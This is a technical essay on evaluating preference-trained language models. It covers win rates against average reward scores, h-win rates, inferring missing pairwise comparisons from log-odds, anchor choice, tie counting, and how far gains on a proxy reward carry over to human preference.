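Increasing the number of responses, n, from 100 to 1,000 raises the average score by another 0.73σ but the win rate by less than one percentage point. In *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) used three language models, storing 512 responses to each of 1,319 grade-school math problems, and found that the average score of the selected response kept rising with n.

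Ties limit how high a win rate can go. Beirami and colleagues give an example with two equally likely replies, one better than the other, where the win rate of best-of-n never exceeds 75%, however large n is. Even if a policy always gives the better reply, the model it is compared with gives the same reply half the time, and each of those ties counts as half a win.

The average and the win rate can also rank the tilt and best-of-n differently. For normal scores, the tilt has the higher average at the same KL divergence. But at the KL divergence of best-of-16, the tilt beats the starting policy 91.2% of the time, compared with 94.1% for best-of-16. The tilt gives extra weight to extremely high scores, which raise the average but add little to the win rate because slightly lower scores are already almost certain to win.

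Gui and colleagues derive the policy with the highest possible win rate for a given KL divergence. It tilts the starting policy by F(r), the share of that policy's responses that score below r, instead of by r itself. Once a response outscores nearly all the others, a higher score cannot increase its weight much. Best-of-n comes within one percentage point of this maximum win rate for every n. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) also uses F(r) instead of the raw score as the training reward, and notes that developers can estimate F(r) once from a stored set of reference responses.

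Training on raw scores tends to reward further improvement in responses that already win almost every comparison. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) compares two responses that beat a reference response 99% and 99.9% of the time. Their scores differ by about 2.3 points, so an exponential tilt with β = 1 multiplies the relative probability of the better one by about 10. A reader would probably notice little difference between them, and the reward model probably can't detect it reliably.

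They therefore replaced the score r with log σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the score of a response that is already good enough. Above that level, gains in r add very little to the transformed score. In the example, the factor of 10 falls to 1.01. They then used PPO to train policies for helpfulness and for harmlessness, some with raw scores and some with transformed ones. At a similar KL divergence, the policies trained with transformed scores produced fewer responses with very low or very high raw scores. These policies also had higher win rates against the supervised baseline at every level of divergence.

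Two other models judged those wins, so the higher win rates are not purely a matter of arithmetic. One was a larger reward model. To keep that judge's win rates from clustering near 100%, Wang and colleagues counted a response as a win only if it beat the 85th percentile of the baseline's scores for helpfulness, or the 95th for harmlessness. The last column of the best-of-n table shows why a higher threshold helps. The ordinary win rates for n = 16 and n = 100 differ by 5 points, while the chances of beating the 95th percentile differ by 43 points.

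### Zhang and Ranganath's theorem

The arithmetic shows that the measures differ but not which one evaluators should use. To address this question, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) ask in *Preference learning made easy* which evaluations the preference data can justify, and they impose two conditions.

The first is preference-consistency. If there is only one prompt, and the policy and the anchor (the fixed opponent) each have only one possible response, the evaluation must be a strictly increasing function h of the probability that people prefer the policy's response to the anchor's, so a response that people prefer more often must get a better result.

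The second is prevalence-consistency. If a policy behaves like policy P 70% of the time and like policy Q the other 30%, its result must be 0.7 times P's result plus 0.3 times Q's. The same rule applies to mixtures of prompts and of anchors, so each comparison counts in proportion to how often it would occur.

Zhang and Ranganath prove that an evaluation meets both conditions if and only if it has the form

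E[h(P(y beats y_0))],

averaged over the prompts, the policy's responses y and the anchor's responses y_0. They call this an h-win rate. The proof breaks the policy, the prompts and the anchor down into single cases. Preference-consistency fixes the value of each case, and prevalence-consistency requires adding them up according to their frequency.

This rules out ranking accuracy on a fixed dataset, which weights responses by how often they occur in the data rather than how often the policy generates them. It also rules out the 5th percentile of the scores, because the percentile of a mixture is generally not the average of its components' percentiles. A developer concerned with the worst responses might still want to know the 5th percentile.

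The theorem does not rule out the average score. If h leaves the probability unchanged, the result is the soft win rate. If h is the logit, log(p/(1 − p)), it undoes the logistic function of the Bradley–Terry model:

logit σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y_0)) = r(x,y) − r(x,y_0).

Averaging this gives the mean difference. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a policy's average score is therefore a logit-transformed win rate plus a constant that depends on the anchor. The theorem does not establish whether method A or B is better, because it is consistent with both the mean, which favors A, and the soft win rate, which favors B.

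The hard win rate qualifies only if the judge's verdicts are certain. If the judge always picks the higher-scoring response, every comparison has a probability of 0 or 1, and the average of these probabilities is the hard win rate. But if the scores stand for people's choice probabilities, the hard win rate counts a 51% preference the same as a 99% preference, which violates the requirement that h be strictly increasing.

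The average score is a transformed win rate only if the Bradley–Terry model correctly describes people's preferences. If 60% of people prefer response A to B and 70% prefer B to C, the model implies that 77.8% prefer A to C. If the real figure is 65%, no set of scores fits all three comparisons.

Another objection to averages is that comparisons may not determine how far apart two rewards are. If the response with the higher reward always wins, as Gui and colleagues assume, comparisons show only the order of the responses. Any increasing transformation of the rewards then fits the data equally well, but it can change which policy has the higher average. Bradley–Terry scores avoid this problem in principle, because the share of people who choose a response indicates the size of the difference. In practice, most datasets have only one judgment per pair, so the size of a score difference depends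 heavily on the assumed logistic curve and on how the reward model generalizes from other pairs.

The choice of h matters less if training is unrestricted. Zhang and Ranganath show that, under the Bradley–Terry model, every h and every anchor lead to the same optimum, a policy that always gives a highest-scoring response. Different choices of h can disagree about policies that fall short of this optimum, including all policies that a KL penalty keeps close to their starting point.

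To find out how much the objective matters in training, Zhang and Ranganath trained Pythia-2.8B with PPO on two preference datasets. They used three versions of h (the plain probability, its logarithm and its logit), four values of β and three sources of preference probabilities. One source was the model that also judged the final comparisons, so its preferences had no error relative to the judge's. The models trained with these 72 combinations won between 34% and 70% of comparisons with the starting model.

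No version of h was consistently best, and tests for differences between the versions gave p-values of 0.54 or more. The error-free source of probabilities gave no consistent advantage either. Changing β had erratic effects. In one series with the logit, the win rates for β = 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 were 69%, 42%, 49% and 69%, although the ideal solution should win less often as β increases the penalty. The final training loss was a better guide to the win rate. Their rank correlation had a p-value of 0.00008, compared with 0.13 for β and 0.97 for the source of the probabilities.

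Zhang and Ranganath conclude that successful optimization matters more than the choice of objective. Their results support this for PPO on a small model. But a p-value doesn't measure the strength of a relationship, and losses computed with different versions of h are not on the same scale. If PPO rarely gets close to the ideal solution, differences between ideal solutions are unlikely to affect the results, but they could matter again with a more reliable training method.

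### Rare and severe failures

Win rates limit how much a single bad response can count. Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, gives an example in which one option always scores 0 and another scores +1 with probability 0.9 and −20 otherwise. The risky option wins 90% of comparisons, but its average score is −1.1. Its soft win rate is also favorable, at 65.8%, because a 20-point loss counts as at most half a win below a tie, whereas the mean includes all 20 points.

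A policy trained on comparisons alone therefore learns to take the risk, and one trained on numerical scores can too. Yu tested group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts their average score from each score and divides the result by the scores' standard deviation. The trained policy took the risky option in all 20 runs. Without the division, it took the safe one. A failure in the group makes the standard deviation large, so dividing by it shrinks the penalty for failing.

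Whitfill and Slocum argue that this problem affects all preference data that record only which response is better. In their example, one model corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100 units, while a second model improves the style of responses to two other prompts by 0.2 units each. The second model wins two of the three prompts, although the first is far more useful.

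They also prove that no training algorithm can always find the best model from such data. Suppose two models differ on two prompts, and each gives the better response to one of them. Two developers agree on which responses are better but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their comparisons are identical, so any algorithm must give both developers the same model, which will be the wrong choice for one of them. Zhang and Ranganath's theorem does not resolve this, because it applies the same h to every prompt. An improvement that 99% of people prefer therefore counts the same whether it corrects a spelling mistake or a dangerous dose.

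The average reward-model score has the same weakness. A Bradley–Terry score difference measures how consistently people choose one response over the other, not how much the choice matters. Nearly everyone would reject both the misspelled answer and the dangerous one, so the two can produce the same score difference. The −20 in Yu's example indicates a serious failure only if the scores measure harm.

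To measure directly how much an improvement matters, Whitfill and Slocum asked five labelers how much they would pay for the better response in more than 25,000 pairs. They then trained one model on these amounts and another with ordinary DPO. On held-out pairs, the payment-trained model favored the preferred response 51.6% of the time, and the DPO model 51.1%. With each pair weighted by the stated payment, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. The payment-trained model did worse on differences of style, at 55.6% against 66.7% for the DPO model.

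In a smaller experiment, labelers also compared entire models that differed on only three prompts. Training on payments selected the model they preferred in 90% of 401 cases, and DPO did so in 83%. The payments were hypothetical and came from few people, so they measure importance only roughly, but they contain information that the choices alone don't.

The right measure therefore depends on the decision. A company that expects users to compare its assistant with another side by side wants to know how often they will choose its assistant. A soft win rate estimates this if the reward model's probabilities are accurate, while a hard win rate estimates how often a judge that always picks the higher-scoring response would choose the company's assistant. The mean score difference suits a developer willing to trade losses on some prompts for gains on others at the rate set by the scores. That trade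 may be unacceptable at any rate for a service that answers medical questions. Its developer would need to count the responses that fall below a safe minimum and have people check what is wrong with them.

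## Beating a rival method without gaining on the supervised baseline

One policy's win rate over another can rise because the first improved or because the second got worse. On HH-RLHF, ORPO's win rate over DPO rose with model size while its win rate over the supervised baseline fell. Both trends make sense if DPO's lead over the baseline shrank as the models grew. Hong and colleagues do not report that lead, but it can be estimated from their other figures.

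### Estimating the missing comparison

The Bradley–Terry model gives each policy a single strength and sets the log-odds of a win, log(p/(1 − p)), equal to the difference between the two policies' strengths. If this model holds, the log-odds of DPO beating the SFT model equal the log-odds of ORPO beating the SFT model minus the log-odds of ORPO beating DPO. For the 1.3-billion-parameter models, ORPO's win rates of 78.0% over SFT and 70.9% over DPO have log-odds of 1.27 and 0.89. The difference, 0.38, corresponds to a 59% win rate for DPO over the SFT model.

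The table applies the same subtraction to all the models. The last two columns are inferences, and the others were measured using a reward model as the judge.

| Dataset and model size | ORPO over SFT | ORPO over DPO | ORPO over PPO | Implied: DPO over SFT | Implied: PPO over SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, 125M | 84.0% | 41.7% | 66.1% | 88% | 73% |
| HH-RLHF, 350M | 82.7% | 49.4% | 79.4% | 83% | 55% |
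| HH-RLHF, 1.3B | 78.0% | 70.9% | 65.9% | 59% | 65% |
| UltraFeedback, 125M | 73.2% | 48.8% | 71.4% | 74% | 52% |
| UltraFeedback, 350M | 80.5% | 50.5% | 85.8% | 80% | 41% |
| UltraFeedback, 1.3B | 69.4% | 57.8% | 65.7% | 62% | 54% |

On this reading, ORPO overtook DPO on HH-RLHF because DPO weakened. DPO's implied lead over the baseline fell from 88% to 59%, while ORPO's measured lead fell by much less. Each model size has its own SFT model, so ORPO's decline means that it improved less on the SFT model of the same size, not that the largest ORPO model writes worse responses than the smallest.

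On UltraFeedback, the estimate for the 350-million-parameter PPO model is below 50%, so PPO probably made that model worse than the SFT model it started from. This fits the low average in PPO's score histogram.

In the March 2024 version of the ORPO paper, the text accompanying the HH-RLHF table gives 78.0% as the highest win rate over SFT. But the highest win rate in the table is 84.0%, and 78.0% is the largest model's win rate. The estimates use the table's figures.

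Hong and colleagues repeated each comparison with three rounds of sampled responses. The variation between rounds adds less than one percentage point of uncertainty to the DPO estimates and about 1.5 points to the 41% for PPO. These figures presumably leave out the variation between training runs, which could be larger. Replacing the logistic curve with the previous section's formula, which assumes normally distributed scores with equal spread, hardly changes the estimates. The three HH-RLHF estimates for DPO become 89%, 83% and 59%, and the estimate for PPO becomes 42%.

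DPO also looks weak in a separate experiment. Hong and colleagues trained Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, and had GPT-4 compare its responses with those of text-davinci-003. The SFT version won 48.4% of comparisons, the version with DPO added won 50.6%, and the ORPO version won 71.8%. The same subtraction implies that DPO would win only about 52% of comparisons with SFT.

A direct comparison of the SFT and DPO models would have been better than any of these estimates. The reward model had already scored both models' responses, so computing their win rate against each other would have required no further training or sampling.

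### A test with every pair measured

*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) introduces regularized preference optimization (RPO), which adds the SFT loss on preferred responses to the DPO loss. Liu, Lu and colleagues compared every pair among RPO, DPO and the reference model from which both started, which lets us check the subtraction. They used GPT-4 as the judge and tested two families of models with about 7 billion parameters, one built on Mistral and one on Google's Gemma.

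| Models and test | RPO over reference | DPO over reference | Predicted RPO over DPO | Measured RPO over DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, MT-Bench (160 questions) | 83.75% | 78.75% | 58.2% | 57.81% |
| Mistral, UltraFeedback (150 examples) | 79.0% | 77.3% | 52.5% | 56.0% |
| Gemma, Argilla-DPO-Mix-7K (150 examples) | 71.7% | 67.3% | 55.2% | 54.0% |
| Gemma, AlpacaEval 2.0 (805 questions) | 80.13% | 79.39% | 51.1% | 52.02% |
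| Gemma, AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | 64.93% | 64.56% | 50.4% | 51.33% |

The first row corrects an apparent error in the published matrix for MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation. The matrix lists DPO as winning 78.75% of the time against RPO and 42.19% against the reference. But it also lists RPO as beating DPO 57.81% of the time and the reference as beating DPO 21.25% of the time, which implies DPO win rates of 42.19% and 78.75%, respectively. The two entries in DPO's row were evidently swapped. The AlpacaEval matrices also label their rows with the Mistral family name, although the accompanying text assigns them to Gemma.

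The predictions are within 3.5 points of the measurements, and sampling error could account for all of the differences. If a policy's true win rate is p, the win rate measured on n independent prompts has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n).

The standard error is 4.1 points for p = 0.56 and n = 150, and 3.9 points for the MT-Bench result, so the MT-Bench agreement to within 0.4 points was partly luck.

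With 805 questions, RPO's 52.02% win rate over DPO has a standard error of 1.8 points and a 95% confidence interval of 48.6% to 55.5%, so RPO could be slightly worse than DPO. A 52.02% win rate would need about 2,350 prompts to rule out a true win rate of 50%.

RPO's lead over DPO looks even smaller when both face the reference model, at 0.74 points (80.13% against 79.39%). This is partly because the same change in log-odds moves a win rate less when the win rate is far from 50%. An increase of 0.1 adds 2.5 points at 50% but only 1.6 at 80%. A 2.02-point lead near 50% should therefore shrink to about 1.3 points against the reference model, and noise can explain the difference between 1.3 and 0.74.

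Subtracting log-odds thus seems accurate to within a few points for closely related models. The implied fall in DPO's win rate over SFT in the ORPO experiments, from 88% to 59%, is much larger than that error. DPO can still work on larger models, since Liu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter DPO models beat their references up to 79% of the time. The judges and data differ between the two papers, but a poorly tuned DPO run explains the 59% at least as well as model size does.

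### When log-odds do not add up

The subtraction assumes that each policy has a single strength, not just that a judge ranks the responses to each prompt consistently. With only a consistent judge and no ties, ORPO's results for the largest HH-RLHF model are compatible with a DPO win rate over SFT anywhere from 7% to 100%. The lower limit applies if DPO beats SFT only on the prompts where DPO beats ORPO and ORPO beats SFT. The single estimate of 59% depends on assuming one strength per policy.

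That assumption fails if different prompts favor different methods. Suppose half the prompts ask for code and half for prose. Method A beats the baseline on 99% of the coding prompts and 50% of the prose prompts, or 74.5% overall. Method B beats it on 80% of both. If log-odds add exactly within each half, A beats B on 96% of the coding prompts and 20% of the prose prompts, or 58% overall, whereas subtracting the overall log-odds would predict 42%. A therefore beats B despite having a lower win rate against the baseline.

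Variation between responses to one prompt can even produce a cycle. Consider three policies whose responses have the following scores with equal probability:

- Policy A scores 2, 4 or 9.
- Policy B scores 1, 6 or 8.
- Policy C scores 3, 5 or 7.

Policy A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in five of the nine possible pairings. All three policies have an average score of 5. A reward model assigned every score, so its rankings of individual responses are consistent.

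When people are the judges, combining their preferences can also create a cycle, even if each person's preferences are transitive (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026, *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*). Suppose one person ranks three responses A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A. Given the first two results, the Bradley–Terry model would predict that 80% prefer A to C, but only 33% do.

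An inconsistent judge causes a different error. Suppose two methods truly beat the baseline 95% and 80% of the time, and log-odds are additive, so the first beats the second 83% of the time. If the judge decides at random in one comparison out of five, these three win rates become 86%, 74% and 76%. Subtracting the log-odds of the 74% rate from those of the 86% rate would predict only 68% for the third. Random verdicts reduce high win rates the most, so comparisons with a weak baseline understate the difference between two good methods.

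In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Xu, Ruis and colleagues measured how often AI judges contradict themselves. They used the 805 AlpacaEval instructions and groups of three models, some with similar and some with very different abilities. They showed the judge each pair of responses in both orders and averaged the verdicts to reduce position bias, a tendency to favor a response because of where it appears.

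GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were intransitive on 4.0% of the instructions when the three models were far apart and on 8.5% when they were close. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the weaker judge, the share was between 21% and 23% in every group. Choosing at random for each pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was only slightly more consistent than chance.

Xu and colleagues also calculated how far each verdict was from the one implied by the other two, using the same subtraction of log-odds. This detects contradictions that stop short of a cycle, such as when a judge strongly prefers A to B and B to C but only slightly prefers A to C. When they averaged over all instructions, they found no cycles among the 20 models they tested, but the smaller contradictions remained and were enough to change the order of some models when the anchor changed. Judge error cannot explain the ORPO results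 in the same way, because a reward model gives each response a fixed score.

### The choice of anchor

*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the choice of anchor matters. Five AI judges compared every pair of 22 models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard-v2.0, a benchmark of difficult user requests and creative writing tasks, making more than 866,000 comparisons in total. For each judge, Don-Yehiya and colleagues could then compare the ranking from all pairs with the rankings produced with each model as the only anchor.

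They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best anchor was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-strength model, at 0.957. The worst was OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the set, at 0.818. The 22 models form 231 pairs, so the best anchor misordered about 5 and the worst about 21. Agreement with a ranking based on human votes was much lower for every anchor, ranging from 0.32 for o3 to 0.58 for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3. Weak models also did badly as anchors.

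An extreme anchor performs poorly because most of its comparisons end the same way. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model, so using it as the anchor on those prompts didn't help rank the others. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative for two models if the models get different results against the anchor. On average, 45% of prompts were informative with o3 as the anchor, and 61% with o3-mini, the best anchor by this measure.

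They also estimated how many prompts an evaluation needs to separate two models when the better one wins 55% of the informative cases. A one-sided test at the 5% level needs 617 informative prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With o3 as the anchor, this means 1,372 prompts in total, nearly twice as many as the benchmark has. A test that also uses the size of each win needs about 930 prompts with an average anchor, which is still more than the benchmark has.

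The supervised baseline is a weak anchor because every method is meant to improve on it. It is needed to tell whether preference training helped, but it is a poor way to rank methods that all beat it about 80% of the time. Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise against relying on an anchor for three or fewer models. Comparing every pair among SFT, DPO and ORPO takes only three comparisons.

For larger sets of models, Xu and colleagues recommend a round-robin tournament, in which every model faces every other, and fit Bradley–Terry strengths to all the results. For their 20 models, this raised the Kendall correlation with Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote on pairs of responses, from 82.1% with a fixed anchor to 86.3%. They also propose choosing opponents of similar strength, as in a Swiss-system chess tournament, which reduces the number of comparisons a new model needs with other models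 from 19 to about 5.

*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that when a single strength value per model cannot describe people's preferences, a ranking fitted to tournament results depends on which pairs and prompts the evaluators sample most. The ranking can change with that mix even when samples are unlimited and preferences stay the same.

### Replacing the anchor with a game

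Nash-style methods drop the fixed opponent and treat alignment as a game between two policies, where each policy's objective is to maximize its win rate against the other. At a Nash equilibrium, changing one policy's responses alone cannot raise its win rate. Since the game is symmetric, an equilibrium policy wins at least 50% of the time against every opponent. Earlier work used this idea to train models, and Hosseini and colleagues apply it when a model generates responses.

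In the example with the three people, a policy that always gives response A loses to C two thirds of the time. A policy that gives each response a third of the time wins half its comparisons with any opponent, so it is the equilibrium. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the policy doesn't need to mix responses, because it can always give the highest-scoring one.

The first of their two algorithms, Best-of-Nash, samples N responses to a prompt and uses a preference model to estimate the probability that each one beats each of the others. It then computes the equilibrium mixture of the N responses and draws the answer from it, whereas Best-of-n picks the highest-scoring response. The second algorithm, Nash Mirror Descent, finds an approximate equilibrium more quickly by starting with equal weights on the N responses and repeatedly giving more weight to those that do well against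 the current mixture.

Hosseini and colleagues measure the distance from equilibrium with the duality gap, which is the highest win rate any opponent can achieve against the policy minus the policy's lowest win rate against any opponent. A policy that always gives response A has a gap of 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, and the equal mixture has a gap of zero. They prove that with enough samples, the gap of Best-of-Nash is at most 3εC, where ε is the preference model's typical error on pairs of responses from the starting policy, and C is larger when that policy rarely generates some of the possible responses. The guarantee is weak if the preference model is inaccurate or the starting policy rarely generates good responses.

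An equilibrium policy may not beat the supervised (SFT) baseline by much. If the baseline always gives response A, a policy that always gives C beats it 67% of the time, while the equilibrium policy wins only 50% of the time against it. But always giving C would lose to B 67% of the time. The equilibrium policy therefore protects against losing to an untested rival, while the win rate over the SFT baseline separately measures how much training helped. Hosseini and colleagues also compared their methods with the SFT model.

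### What a baseline isolates

The starting point of a comparison determines which stages of training contribute to the win rate. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) began with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which was already trained to follow instructions. They trained it further on 4,000 demonstrations written by GPT-5.1, some for adults and some for children. Their method, PARED, trains a simple classifier to tell these demonstrations from the policy's responses, using features such as length, topic and helpfulness. PARED then rewards responses that resemble the demonstrations.

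They also tested reinforcement learning directly on helpfulness and harmlessness scores, and DPO with the demonstrations as preferred responses and the model's own responses as rejected ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared each policy with the original Instruct model on 400 prompts for each audience, judging every pair in both orders. A tie means it picked different responses in the two orders. Wiliński and colleagues leave ties out of their win rates, but the last column counts each tie as half a win.

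| Training | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties | Win rate with ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 522 | 139 | 139 | 79.0% | 73.9% |
| DPO | 214 | 242 | 344 | 46.9% | 48.3% |
| SFT, then DPO | 556 | 122 | 122 | 82.0% | 77.1% |
| SFT, then direct reward | 494 | 175 | 131 | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| SFT, then PARED | 599 | 99 | 102 | 85.8% | 81.3% |

SFT followed by DPO achieved a win rate of 82.0%, only three points above the 79.0% for SFT alone, and the confidence intervals overlap. Subtracting the log-odds gives an implied win rate of 55% for the SFT+DPO model over the SFT model. Without SFT, DPO did not improve on the Instruct model.

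Reinforcement learning on the direct scores is a clearer case. The resulting model beat the Instruct model 73.8% of the time, but the SFT model it started from beat the Instruct model more often. The final model's implied win rate over the SFT model is 43%, so this last stage of training probably made the model worse, though it would look like part of a success if the Instruct model were the only baseline.

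Wiliński and colleagues warn that win rates against a shared reference do not establish how two trained policies would rank head to head. For Gemma 3 4B, they also compared the SFT model directly with two PARED models trained at different learning rates, which control the size of each training step. Against the Instruct model, SFT alone won 50.1%, and SFT followed by PARED won 61.8% with the higher learning rate and 61.5% with the lower one. Adding each PARED model's gain over SFT to 50% predicts that they would beat the SFT model 61.7% and 61.4% of the time. The measured win rates were 65.9% (confidence interval 61.8% to 69.7%) and 62.2% (58.0% to 66.3%). The predictions were right that both PARED models would win more often than the SFT model, but they were 4.2 and 0.8 points too low.

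### How to count ties

Leaving out ties exaggerates a lead because it ignores the prompts on which the judge found no consistent difference. If a share t of the comparisons are ties, counting each as half a win multiplies the win rate's distance from 50% by 1 − t. The direct DPO run tied in 344 of 800 comparisons (43%), so counting ties moves its win rate from 46.9% to (214 + 172)/800 = 48.3%, a little over half as far below 50%.

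The evidence against parity is the same whether ties are excluded or counted as half a win. Counting them as half reduces the variance of each comparison from p(1 − p) to p(1 − p) − t/4. The standard error is 1.3 points over all 800 comparisons and 2.3 points over the 456 without ties. Either way, the DPO result is about 1.3 standard errors below 50%, which does not establish that DPO made the model worse.

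How ties are counted can also reverse a ranking. Training Gemma directly on the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, without SFT, gave 236 wins, 109 losses and 455 ties against the Instruct model. SFT followed by PARED, with the higher learning rate, gave 352 wins, 218 losses and 230 ties. Excluding ties, the first model has the higher win rate, 68.4% to 61.8%. Counting each tie as half a win, the two are nearly level, with the second ahead by 58.4% to 57.9%. The first model wins a larger share of the comparisons in which the judge prefers one response, but more than half of its comparisons are ties.

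Benchmarks differ in how they treat ties. *SP^2DPO* (2026), a variant of DPO, counts each tie as half a win when it reports win rates on Arena-Hard-Auto. Its results are therefore not directly comparable with win rates that omit ties, even if the opponent and the judge are the same.

### What each pattern supports

Different patterns of change in a method's win rates over the rival and over the supervised baseline support different conclusions, and the ORPO tables contain an example of each pattern. The baseline in these examples is the SFT model of the same size, so a higher win rate over it means the method improved more on that model. These conclusions hold only if the changes are larger than the sampling error.

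| Win rate that rises | Example | What it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over the rival only | HH-RLHF, 350M to 1.3B: over DPO from 49.4% to 70.9%, over SFT from 82.7% to 78.0% | The method gained ground on this rival | Whether the rival weakened or the two methods do well on different prompts; a direct comparison of the rival with SFT would help decide |
| Over the baseline only | UltraFeedback, 125M to 350M: over SFT from 73.2% to 80.5%, over DPO nearly level at 48.8% and 50.5% | The method added more to the SFT model | Whether the rival improved by as much, as the implied rise in DPO's win rate over SFT from 74% to 80% suggests |
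| Over both | UltraFeedback, 125M to 350M: over SFT from 73.2% to 80.5%, over PPO from 71.4% to 85.8% | The method added more to the SFT model and gained ground on this rival | How much of the gain on the rival comes from the rival's decline; PPO's implied win rate over SFT fell from 52% to 41% |

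## How much of a score gain carries over to human preference

The formulas so far use a single score both to guide the policy and to decide which response wins. In practice, developers optimize a proxy score r instead of the gold score J, which could be the average rating that many people would give the response. (From here on, J is this gold score, not the training objective it stood for earlier.) Only part of a gain in r is a gain in J, and the rest is error.

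### Selection on error

Suppose a proxy gives each response the score r = J + ε, where J is the response's quality and the error ε averages zero and is independent of J. The proxy is unbiased because its scores are right on average at every level of quality. But a response can score high because it is good or because its error happens to be positive, so the scores of the highest-scoring responses are too high on average.

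If J and ε are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point, they contribute equally to differences in score, so a response that scores 2 points above average is, on average, 1 point better in quality, and the other point is error. Best-of-16 picks a response that scores an average of 2.50 points above the mean (1.77 standard deviations of √2 points each), but its quality is only 1.25 points above the mean. The gap arises because picking the top score favors candidates with positive errors, even though the reward model is no less accurate and its errors average zero across all 16 candidates.

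*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) calls this effect regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it. The paper describes it as the most fundamental and unavoidable cause of overoptimization.

Averaging several judgments reduces the effect if their errors are independent. In the example, half of the score gain carries over with one judgment, two thirds with the average of two, and four fifths with the average of four. Reward models trained on the same preference data probably share many errors, which averaging cannot remove.

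### When proxy and gold scores are jointly normal

Let r and J be jointly normal across the starting policy's responses to a prompt, with standard deviations σ_r and σ_J and correlation ρ. The average quality of the responses with a given proxy score then lies on a straight line:

E[J | r] = μ_J + ρ(σ_J/σ_r)(r − μ_r).

An exponential tilt reweights responses by their proxy score alone. It changes how often each score occurs, but not the average quality of the responses with that score. At a KL divergence of d, the tilt raises the mean proxy score by σ_r√(2d). Substituting this rise into the line gives

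gold gain = ρσ_J√(2d).

The tilt does not change the spread of the proxy scores, so the gold scores also remain normal with standard deviation σ_J. The earlier win-rate formula for equal spreads, Φ(Δ/(σ√2)), then gives

gold win rate over the starting policy = Φ(ρ√d).

At d = 1 and ρ = 0.5, the new policy wins 84% of comparisons under the proxy but only 69% under the gold judge. The table gives other cases.

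| KL divergence d | Proxy win rate | Gold, ρ = 0.8 | Gold, ρ = 0.5 | Gold, ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 76% | 71% | 64% | 58% |
| 1 | 84% | 79% | 69% | 62% |
| 2 | 92% | 87% | 76% | 66% |
| 4 | 98% | 95% | 84% | 73% |

Since ρ√d equals √(ρ²d), an imperfect proxy has the same effect on the gold win rate as reducing the divergence from d to ρ²d. With ρ = 0.5, the policy needs four times the divergence to reach a given gold win rate that it would need with a perfect proxy. For example, the win rate reaches 76% at d = 0.5 under the proxy and at d = 2 under the gold judge.

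The share of the gain that carries over depends on the units. In standard deviations, the gold gain is ρ times the proxy gain. For an unbiased proxy with independent errors, ρ equals σ_J/σ_r, so the share in points is ρ². With ρ = 0.5, half of the gain carries over in standard deviations but only a quarter in points.

The same linear relationship holds for best-of-n, which also selects by proxy score alone. For n = 16 and ρ = 0.5, the gold score rises by 0.88σ_J. The selected response beats a newly sampled one 94% of the time according to the proxy and about 74% of the time according to the gold judge.

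In this model, more optimization raises the average gold score whenever ρ is positive, even if the proxy is poor. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) confirms this for best-of-n in a simulation that adds a random error to each sample's true quality and picks the sample with the highest total from up to 65,536. With normally distributed errors, the true quality of the selected sample rose steadily with the number of samples. This increase is not guaranteed if the errors have heavy tails, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than under a normal distribution.

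Experiments with reward models only sometimes fit the normal model. In one experiment, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* found almost no drop in gold scores as the KL divergence grew, which fits the model, but other results did not. Gao and colleagues saw gold scores rise and then fall, which a straight-line relationship between proxy score and quality cannot produce.

### What a correlation guarantees

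Without the assumption of normality, a correlation guarantees much less. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proves a lower limit on the gold gain that holds for any joint distribution of the two scores:

gold gain/σ_J ≥ (1/ρ)·(proxy gain/σ_r − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)).

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, which is the average of (r − 1)² over responses from the starting policy, where r is the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one. Large ratios count for much more than in the KL divergence.

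For an exponential tilt of normally distributed proxy scores, χ² equals e^(2d) − 1. With a correlation of ρ = 0.5 and a divergence of d = 0.1, the guaranteed gold gain is 0.08σ_J, compared with 0.22σ_J if the two scores are jointly normal. Above a divergence of about 0.28, the lower limit on the gold gain is negative, so the correlation no longer rules out a loss. Mroueh extends the √KL upper limit on gain to the gold score, where it depends on how much the proxy overestimates quality.

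Neither limit gives the actual gain. For an ideal tilt, the gold gain equals Cov(J, w), the covariance between the gold score J and the weight w by which the tilt multiplies each response's probability. Researchers can estimate this gain without training a model by collecting gold scores for the starting policy's responses and reweighting them. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) also calculates the gain from the starting policy's responses and their reward-model scores, and it analyzes gains measured with a different reward from the one optimized.

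### The PACE forecast

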